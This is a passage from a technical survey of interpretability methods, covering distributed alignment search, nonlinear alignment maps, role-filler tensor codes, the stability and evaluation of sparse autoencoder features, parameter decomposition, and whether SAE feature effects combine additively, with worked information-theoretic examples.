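Unlike ablation, retrieval also depends on the scale of the coordinates. Suppose a block has two coordinates, one equal to ten times a style signal and the other equal to a content signal of normal size. The nearest neighbours will mostly match in style, even though the content can be read from the second coordinate. Zeroing the block would remove both coordinates regardless of their scale. An invertible map can create such differences in scale, but a rotation can't. Some of the gain from 7.2 to 16.1 may therefore come from stretching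 the space rather than from a cleaner separation.

### Searching for a subspace with a given causal role

Distributed alignment search (DAS) builds the intervention into the training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their tasks is to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z), that is, whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm works out whether w = x, then whether y = z, and compares the two results. DAS looks for a subspace that holds each intermediate result:

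1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations for both.
2. Rotate both sets of activations, replace the base's coordinates in the chosen subspace with the source's, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish from the altered activations and record its answer.
4. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with the matching intermediate result from the source input.
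5. Adjust the rotation, and nothing in the network, so that the two answers agree more often.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the high-level model agree. In the two-neuron example, let the base have a = 1 and b = 1 and the source a = −1 and b = 1. Swapping z₁ changes the answer for A to −1 and leaves the answer for B at 1, as it should. Swapping the first neuron instead makes h₁ + h₂ equal 0, which doesn't determine the answer for A.

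*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with one block per variable and a spare block for irrelevant activity, the same layout as z = Qh. In the original method, the researcher must choose the size of each block. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the sizes during training.

In a network with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation of the first hidden layer that gave an accuracy of 1.00 for the two equalities. Swapping groups of neurons gave at most 0.60 in a direct search, and 0.73 with the neurons closest to the learned subspaces, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The measured accuracies are the best of three runs, on the data used to find the rotation. In the third layer, no method did much better than guessing.

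A high score doesn't show what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace for w = x for a smaller one that held the identity of w, and found none (0.51), so the subspace seems to represent the relation itself. They ran the same test on BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One subspace seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but it contained a separate subspace for each word and so represented the two words rather than the relation between them.

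### Why the permitted maps must be limited

Nothing in the logic of swapping requires the map to be a rotation. Any invertible map would do, including a nonlinear one, and a network might well store a variable in a nonlinear form. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, one can align any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

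- One can list all possible inputs, as one can with texts of finite length.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct pattern, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input, compute the intermediate result the algorithm requires, and place it in a block. After a swap, the reverse map can produce a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Recoding X₁ and X₂ so that one unit equals their exclusive-or works in the same way.

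The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The maps aligned the models perfectly with an algorithm for this task even when the models had random weights and couldn't solve it. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes a network that solves the task. Rotations came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their alignment improved roughly as the model learned the task.

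The nonlinear maps also erased differences between layers. In a small network for the equality task, accuracy with rotations dropped sharply by the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was near its maximum in every layer. Whether a variable is found in layer 1 can therefore depend as much on the kind of map as on the network.

Success on new inputs gives a partial check, provided the inputs differ from the training data in a way that would defeat memorization. The nonlinear maps worked on new examples drawn from the same source as the training data but failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, so the usual practice of holding back some examples isn't enough.

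Limiting the maps to linear ones is convenient, but the better justification is that later layers take weighted sums of activations. The limit may also exclude little that matters in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but this is weak evidence that none exists because few studies had looked beyond linear maps.

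A linear map can still find structure that the network never learned if the layer is very wide. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights and 16-dimensional inputs. In small networks, DAS did no better than guessing, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. Running the same search on an untrained network of equal width shows how much of a score comes from the search alone.

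### Units that combine a role and a filler

Splitting a layer into blocks works best when each function or variable adds its own contribution. Word order is a problem for such a scheme. If a layer represents a sentence by adding one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same total. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks multiply a vector for each word, called the filler, by a vector for its position, called the role:

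h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. The matrix W and the vector b then map the sum to the layer's activations. If each vector is a single number, with cats = 1, dogs = −1, subject = 1 and object = −1, the two nouns in "cats chase dogs" give 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, while those in "dogs chase cats" give −2. Adding the nouns without roles gives 0 for both sentences.

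In a code like this, no single direction stands for word order. Before W is applied, exchanging the two nouns changes the sum by

(f_cats − f_dogs) ⊗ (r_subject − r_object),

which depends on the nouns as well as the roles. A search for one direction that means "order" can therefore succeed on one pair of words and fail on the next. Linear subspaces do not miss everything, however. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the word in each role, so one block for the subject and another for the object would work. What that split leaves out is that both blocks use the same vectors for words.

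One could also treat every combination, such as "cats as subject", as a separate feature to add. For one set of lists in the study, with 300 nouns and 12 roles, that would take 3,600 unrelated vectors, while the product takes 312 vectors plus the shared W and b.

McCoy and colleagues tested the proposal by fitting the formula to a network's activations, replacing the activations with the fitted values, and checking whether the network still gave the right answer. They used GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and tested it on arithmetic, logic, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced its activations for the task's input in every layer. With roles chosen for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. Accuracy was lower when every word had the same role.

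They also edited one combination at a time. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, they subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as an object adjective and added the one for "polite" as a subject adjective. An edit succeeded if GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence itself had been changed. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

These results alone don't rule out a separate vector for each combination. To test that, the researchers fitted the formula to smaller networks that rearrange letters, leaving out some combinations, such as the letter C in third place. If a network stored each combination separately, the fitted formula would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. With three missing, for example, guessing which letter goes where succeeds one time in six. When several combinations were missing, the formula did much better than guessing in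 nearly every type of network. It also did so for seven language models' activations at the period after a list or sentence.

The method depends on the set of roles the researcher chooses, and a good fit doesn't show that this set is the simplest one. For example, roles based on position from both ends of a sequence can reproduce roles based only on position from the left. But a larger set doesn't always fit better. In the letter networks, 729 roles based on neighbouring letters fit worse than 21 based on position.

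In GPT-OSS, these units also extend beyond a single token. The researchers could usually change a word's identity by editing only that word's activations, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited other tokens' activations. Decomposing activations one token at a time could therefore capture which word is present but miss much of the information about its role.

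## Are sparse features a unique set of units?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a layer's activations alone, whereas the methods in the previous section start from a function or variable that the researcher has already named. Researchers then work out what each direction, or feature, responds to. SAEs trained on the same layer can find different features depending on the dictionary size and the random initialization, so the features are not a unique set of units. Changing either can also change how much synergy a decomposition finds.

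### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with two layers. The encoder turns a layer's activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(Wx + b).

The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of these directions, plus a constant:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + c.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimize the average of

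‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. This penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features on each input.

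This preference for few active features might undo superposition. The small network from the first section stored five features in two dimensions, as the corners of a pentagon. Suppose only one feature is active, at strength 1. Infinitely many mixtures of the five features would produce the same two coordinates. One mixture is the active feature alone, with a total strength of 1. Another leaves that feature out and gives each of its two neighbours a strength of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. The penalty favors the first mixture, which is the correct one, because its total strength is lower.

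Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Unlike a rotation, an SAE's recoding is not guaranteed to be invertible, so its features may carry less information about a target than the activations do.

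### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

The same study made an early case for using features rather than neurons as units. Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of the features in the smallest SAE and measured each feature's correlation with every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use each explanation to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

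Some features also affected the model's behavior in the expected way. One responded to mistakes in code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

Low correlations with neurons show that an SAE finds new units, but they don't show that these are the right units, because random directions would usually correlate weakly with single neurons too. Steering shows that a feature affects the model, but features from a different dictionary might do so equally well. The advantage of SAE features over neurons also looks smaller than it did in 2024, because Arora and colleagues found that neurons can explain subject-verb agreement as compactly as SAE features do.

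### What changes when the dictionary grows

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether an SAE with the right dictionary size finds a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units divides into smaller ones.

One test of completeness used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. It added, or "stitched", features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added feature supplies something the smaller SAE lacked; if it rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing and the stitched version counts it twice. Features tended to lower the error when their closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and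 0 means perpendicular.

The smaller SAEs were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Error kept falling as the SAEs grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, although the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44.

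Many features in larger SAEs are finer versions of features in smaller ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, this feature split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Larger SAEs also combine features. The penalty on total feature strength helps undo superposition, but it can also favor combinations and hide simpler features. Suppose a layer represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a blue square takes a total strength of 2 with two separate features, but only 1.41 with a single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them. With three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of nine combinations therefore has a lower penalty than one of six separate properties, even though it contains nothing new.

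To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features, used about four of them per direction and explained 55.47% of the variance. The meta-SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts came from. It answered correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, while guessing would get 20%.

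That test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random features, so a rough match in topic would often be enough. The meta-SAE also left almost half of the variance unexplained. A comparison with ordinary small SAEs is more convincing. Leask and colleagues replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the most similar direction from an SAE trained on activations, then retrained the encoder, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The parts of a large dictionary's features therefore resemble the features that a small dictionary finds.

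### How splitting a feature creates synergy

Suppose a feature F is active exactly when the target T is 1, which happens half the time. F carries 1 bit about T, and all of it is unique if the other features carry no information about T. Now suppose a larger SAE replaces F with F₁ and F₂, each active a quarter of the time and never together. For example, F might respond to base64 text, F₁ to its letters and F₂ to its digits.

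F₁ and F₂ together still determine T. If F₁ is active, T must be 1. If F₁ is inactive, T is 1 with a probability of 1/3, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.918 bits. So

I(F₁;T) = 1 − ¾ × 0.918 = 0.311 bits,

and F₂ carries the same amount. Under MMI, the bit that was unique to F becomes 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.69 bits of synergy.

A split can also be uneven. A feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this problem feature absorption. In the last row of the table, a general feature is active on 45% of inputs and a separate feature covers the remaining 5%. All values are in bits and are calculated with MMI.

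| Units | First alone | Second alone | Both | Redundant | Unique to first | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and an unrelated feature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F split into equal halves | 0.311 | 0.311 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.689 |
| F with a tenth split off | 0.758 | 0.052 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.706 | 0.242 |

For the equal split, the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues gives the same atoms as MMI, because F₁ and F₂ have identical relationships with T. Any measure without negative atoms must give at least 0.377 bits of synergy, the net synergy. Shared exclusions gives only 0.085 bits because its redundancy is negative, at −0.292 bits.

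None of this synergy reflects computation that the network still has to do. F₁ and F₂ are never active together, so a later neuron can recover F by adding them. When F is split more finely, each feature carries less information. With ten equal parts, each carries 0.05 bits, and the average degree of redundancy, r, falls from 1 to 0.52.

Combining features can raise or lower synergy, depending on the target. Suppose three colors and three shapes are equally likely and independent. If the target is whether an object is a blue square, the "blue" and "square" features carry 0.197 bits each and 0.503 bits together, so the synergy under MMI is 0.306 bits. A "blue square" feature carries all 0.503 bits by itself. But if the target is whether the object is blue, the "blue" feature carries all 0.918 bits, while the three features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles carry only 0.197 bits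 each.

No published study appears to have computed a PID directly over SAE features, so the size of these effects in a real dictionary is unknown. One obstacle is the number of features, since a dictionary of 98,304 has almost 5 billion pairs. Another is that most features are rarely active. If a feature is active on 0.2% of tokens and the researcher records only whether it is active, it can carry at most 0.021 bits about any target, averaged over all tokens. Studying only the tokens where a feature is likely to be active would give larger values but also change the probabilities the decomposition depends on.

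### Does another random seed find the same features?

Even with a fixed dictionary size, training the same SAE twice can give different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

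The order of the features is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching between the two dictionaries. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. With seven more SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each and different random seeds shared only 30% of their features.

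Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would learn the same feature.

Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU.

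Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that don't recur in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most features recurred in either nearly every SAE or almost none. The higher average may partly reflect the smaller dictionary and a looser matching standard, which compared only decoder directions.

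The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Because the unstable features were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

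Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs span similar subspaces. Some similarity is unavoidable, because the subspaces have an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the layer's, and any two subspaces that fill 60% of a layer must overlap in at least 20% of it. Similarity could also arise if two SAEs described the same plane with different pairs of directions, neither of which was more correct. The subspace would then be a better unit than the individual feature. The stable features are the safer choice for a decomposition, although leaving out the unstable ones may also leave out information about the target.

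### Can standard tests identify the right features?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, how well people or models can describe its features, and how useful those features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores mean that an SAE has found the right features. They created artificial activations by adding up features from a known set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

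When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other kinds of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK did well here but was unstable in the seed experiments. One possible reason is that the activations of real models are not sums of independent features.

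For real models there is no list of correct features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and imposed one of three restrictions:

- The decoder directions stay fixed at random values.
- The decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
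- The encoder directions stay fixed at random values.

The table gives the variance explained by one kind of SAE (JumpReLU) and the scores of another (BatchTopK) on a test of editing facts. The test rewards changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
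| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The SAE with its decoder kept near random values also scored almost as well on interpretability (0.88 compared with 0.90). But this constraint still lets the decoder learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that value. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would almost never be that similar to the chosen one. The SAEs with fully random decoders or encoders are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse in both rows of the table.

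An SAE with a fully random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, on a test of detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature. That test uses only the feature strengths, which the encoder could still learn. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs in general. The results show that dictionaries with quite different directions can get similar scores, so a high score isn't enough to identify a unique dictionary.

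Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical test to ask which features are relevant to a particular target. With 512 candidate features, some will seem to predict the target by chance. The test therefore creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no link to the target beyond what the real features provide. A simple classifier then receives all the features and knockoffs, and each feature gets the score

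W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.

Irrelevant features should have negative scores about as often as positive ones, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many strongly positive ones are false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this test to the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, using the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from movie reviews as the target. With an expected false discovery rate of 10%, the test selected 129 features, about a quarter. The rest could still be real features that are unrelated to sentiment, such as features for dates or place names, so the test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that they are noise or spurious correlations.

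The test can also reject features that carry information about sentiment. It counts a feature as relevant only if the feature helps to predict sentiment once all the other features are known. If two features are exact copies, neither adds anything to the other, so both count as irrelevant even if each predicts sentiment perfectly. In PID terms, the test can miss redundant information. Its guarantee depends on how well a Gaussian distribution describes the features, and a feature that is usually 0 is far from Gaussian.

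### The most active features are not the cleanest

An average over all features can hide problems in the few that contribute most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, therefore ranked features by dominance, the average share of a dictionary's total activity that comes from one feature. They argue that a good dictionary should meet five criteria:

- Each feature stands for one concept.
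- No two features stand for the same concept.
- The dictionary covers all the concepts.
- Every feature is active on some inputs.
- Few features are active on any one input.

They evaluated more than 600 SAEs. To test whether a feature had a single meaning, they had a language model read a description of it and then rank three pieces of text by how strongly the feature should respond. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven kinds of SAE. In a separate test on artificial data with known concepts, which needed no language model as a judge, the dominant features were also less pure.

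Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs closely resemble the split of F into F₁ and F₂. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same test word by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Of the redundant pairs they examined, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions in the text. If both members of such a pair help to predict a target, a decomposition could show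 synergy between them even though they have nearly the same effect on later layers.

"Redundant" here refers to the features' decoder directions, not to the information their activity carries about a target. Two features with identical decoder directions can share little information in the PID sense if they are active on different inputs.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

One response to these problems is to look for units in the network's weights. Parameter decomposition writes the full set of weights as a sum,

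θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K,

and searches for components such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

In the pentagon network, for example, the first layer multiplies the five input features by a matrix with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. This matrix is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one column and sets the rest to 0. If only the third feature is active, removing the matrices for the other four features changes nothing, because their columns multiply zeros. The method can therefore find five units in a layer with two neurons.

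The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimates how much each component contributes to the output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call it impractical because it needs so much computing power and is so sensitive to its settings. Their replacement trains a second network to predict which components matter on each input, then checks those predictions by randomly ablating the components that should not matter. If the output changes, training adjusts the components and the predictions. The new method recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than the original did, and it handled slightly larger networks.

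Random ablation can miss rare but harmful combinations. For example, two components may back each other up, so that removing either is harmless but removing both is not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, that searches for the most damaging ablations and adds a penalty to encourage simpler components. The two earlier methods had worked mainly on toy models, although other researchers had applied the stochastic version to parts of a larger model. Goodfire, the company behind the new method, has used it on a complete language model, including the attention layers. That model has 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 Small.

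Decomposing weights instead of activations could prevent some feature splitting. An SAE can add a feature for base64 digits without taking anything away from its other features, but the components of a parameter decomposition must add up to the original weights. If the network uses the same weights for letters and digits, splitting those weights between two components would make both necessary for every character, which the method penalizes. Still, a set of weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and the result depends on the penalties. Repeating the decomposition with different seeds would show how consistently the method finds the same components.

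Using these components in a PID would also require choosing a signal to record. Weights are the same for every input, so the signal would have to be something that varies, such as each component's contribution to the layer's output.

### Choosing features for a purpose

Units can be useful without being unique. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis about the behavior being explained, so someone who proposes a feature as the unit should also check whether single neurons or a larger population explain the behavior equally well.

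This is a good answer for detecting or changing something. A feature that detects errors in code is useful even if another SAE divides it into three. It's less satisfactory for a PID, because choosing the dictionary in which one feature best matches the target almost guarantees low synergy. It would be better to choose the dictionary without using that target, for example by how well its features reproduce the model's behavior on other tasks, and then repeat the analysis with other seeds and dictionary sizes.

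When a pair of features shows synergy, one can test whether it comes from a split by replacing the pair with a single record of whether either feature is active and measuring the information about the target again. For F₁ and F₂, this record keeps the whole bit, so the two features act as one broader feature. If the target is the exclusive-or of two independent features that are each active half of the time, the record keeps only 0.31 bits, because the target depends on whether one or both are active and the record doesn't show which.

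## Do learned features make joint effects easier to predict?

When researchers use SAE features to change a model's behavior, they often add or remove several at once. If the effects of separate features simply add up, testing each feature alone is enough to predict the effect of any combination. Otherwise, researchers have to test combinations, and 16 features have 65,536 of them. In recent experiments, adding up separate effects predicted joint effects better for SAE features than for random directions in the same subspace. But features can still have synergy even when their effects add up.

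### Interactions and Shapley values

Take a group of features, keep only those in a set S, and remove the others from the model's activations. Let g(S) be the model's response, such as how strongly it prefers one answer over another. For two features, the interaction is

g(both) − g(first) − g(second) + g(neither).

Suppose the response is 1 with neither feature, 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 7 with both. The first feature adds 2 on its own and the second adds 1, so if their effects simply added, the response with both would be 4. The interaction is the difference between the actual and expected responses, 7 − 4 = 3, or equivalently 7 − 3 − 2 + 1. In a larger group, the interaction between two features can depend on which others are present, so researchers average it over many combinations of the other features.

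The Shapley value, a score from game theory, is the average change a feature makes over all possible orders of adding the features. The first feature here adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The second feature's is 2.5. Together they account for the whole rise from 1 to 7, with the interaction split equally between them. But a model with responses of 1 with neither feature, 4.5 with only the first, 3.5 with only the second and 7 with both would have the same Shapley values and no interaction.

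*SPEX* (2025) makes this criticism of Shapley values and searches directly for the few large interactions that often drive a language model's output. *Faith-Shap* (2022) instead extends the Shapley value to pairs and larger groups by finding the scores that best reproduce g over all subsets. Which scores fit best depends on how the subsets are weighted. With 16 features, the Shapley weighting gives the subsets of one feature about four times as much total weight as the subsets of eight. If every subset is weighted equally, the subsets of eight get about 800 times as much total weight as the subsets of one.

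### Testing 16 features at a time

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well separate effects predict joint ones in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested six behaviors, including subject-verb agreement, copying a name, recalling a fact and making a greater-than comparison. For each prompt, they followed these steps:

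1. They selected the 16 most active features at one layer and token position.
2. They drew 384 random subsets, giving each feature an even chance of being in or out. For each subset, they subtracted the contributions of the features that were out and left everything else in the activations unchanged, including whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
3. They let the model finish and recorded the response, such as the difference between its scores for the right and wrong verb.
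4. They used 256 of the subsets to fit one fixed effect per feature, then predicted the responses for the other 128.

The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the response's variance that the features' separate effects leave unexplained. In the two-feature example, the best additive prediction is wrong by 0.75 for each of the four subsets. The squared error is 0.5625 and the variance is 5.1875, so SAR is about 0.11.

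Across the 18 combinations of model and behavior, the median SAR ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance. These high shares partly reflect the layer and size of the intervention. For copying in Mistral, SAR was 0.177 at layer 8 but only 0.020 at layer 24, the layer used in the main tests. SAR also fell from early to late layers in seven of the eight other comparisons. One likely reason is that a late change passes through less of the network before reaching the output. Subtracting only half of each contribution lowered SAR in eight of nine cases, as expected if the response is smooth and therefore closer to linear over short distances.

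*ProxySPEX* (2025) reports the opposite trend with attention heads as units. In Llama 3.1 8B, interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in deeper layers than in earlier ones. The experiment used history questions and removed heads from three layers at a time, so the difference may come from the task or the intervention as well as the units.

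### Learned features and random rotations

If the rest of the network were exactly linear, SAR would be 0 for any set of directions, so a low SAR doesn't by itself show that SAE features are good units. Ma and colleagues therefore divided the same subspace in other ways. They put the 16 contributions into the columns of a matrix D and replaced D with DQ, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix that leaves the vector of ones unchanged. The 16 columns of DQ span the same subspace and have the same sum as the original contributions.

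The comparison used eight such rotations on each of 100 prompts per combination. The learned features had the lower median SAR in all 18 combinations, but the gap varied widely.

| Model and behavior | SAR, learned features | SAR, rotated pieces | Prompts on which learned features did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
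| Gemma, recalling facts | 0.0556 | 0.0943 | 92% |
| Gemma, identifying who receives an object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, greater-than | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

One might suspect that the rotated pieces are simply larger, so that removing them pushes the model further from its normal state. On average they aren't. Let δᵢ be the contribution of feature i. When each piece has an even chance of removal, the mean squared length of what is removed is

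¼ ‖δ₁ + … + δ₁₆‖² + ¼ (‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ₁₆‖²).

The first term depends only on the total, which Q preserves. The second term depends on the sum of the squared lengths, which any orthogonal matrix preserves. By the same reasoning, the removals vary by the same amount in every direction of the subspace, so the gap must come from how the pieces divide the subspace.

The rotation test can detect that later layers respond to the features separately. For example, suppose three features contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the response is the square of the first feature's strength. When whole features are removed, that strength depends only on whether the first feature remains (1 if it does, 0 if not), so SAR is 0. One permitted rotation replaces the features with the pieces (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). All three pieces affect the first feature's strength, and SAR rises to 0.23.

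However, the rotated pieces also produce stranger activations. In this example, some subsets leave the first feature at a strength of −⅓ or 1⅓, although a standard SAE never assigns a negative strength. Removing learned features can also produce unusual combinations, but each feature is either absent or at its original strength. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the model handles activations it doesn't normally produce.

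The rotations also change the lengths of the pieces and the angles between them, although the sum of the squared lengths stays the same. Suppose the three perpendicular features have lengths of 2, 1 and 1, and the response is the squared length of whatever remains. This response favors no direction, yet SAR is 0 for the features and 0.13 for the pieces produced by the same rotation. A stricter control would rotate all 16 contributions together around their total, which would preserve every length and angle.

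Even a large gap shows only that learned features do better than random rotations. Saha and colleagues searched for rotations that separate two tasks, but Ma and colleagues did not search for the rotation with the lowest SAR, so better directions may exist in the same subspace. The test also varies only the 16 most active features, so it cannot detect interactions between these and weaker features.

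### How much do pairs improve the predictions?

Ma and colleagues then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of features. They measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual responses for new subsets. Average rank fidelity rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and it improved in all 18 combinations. Adding 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms instead did worse in every combination, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more terms.

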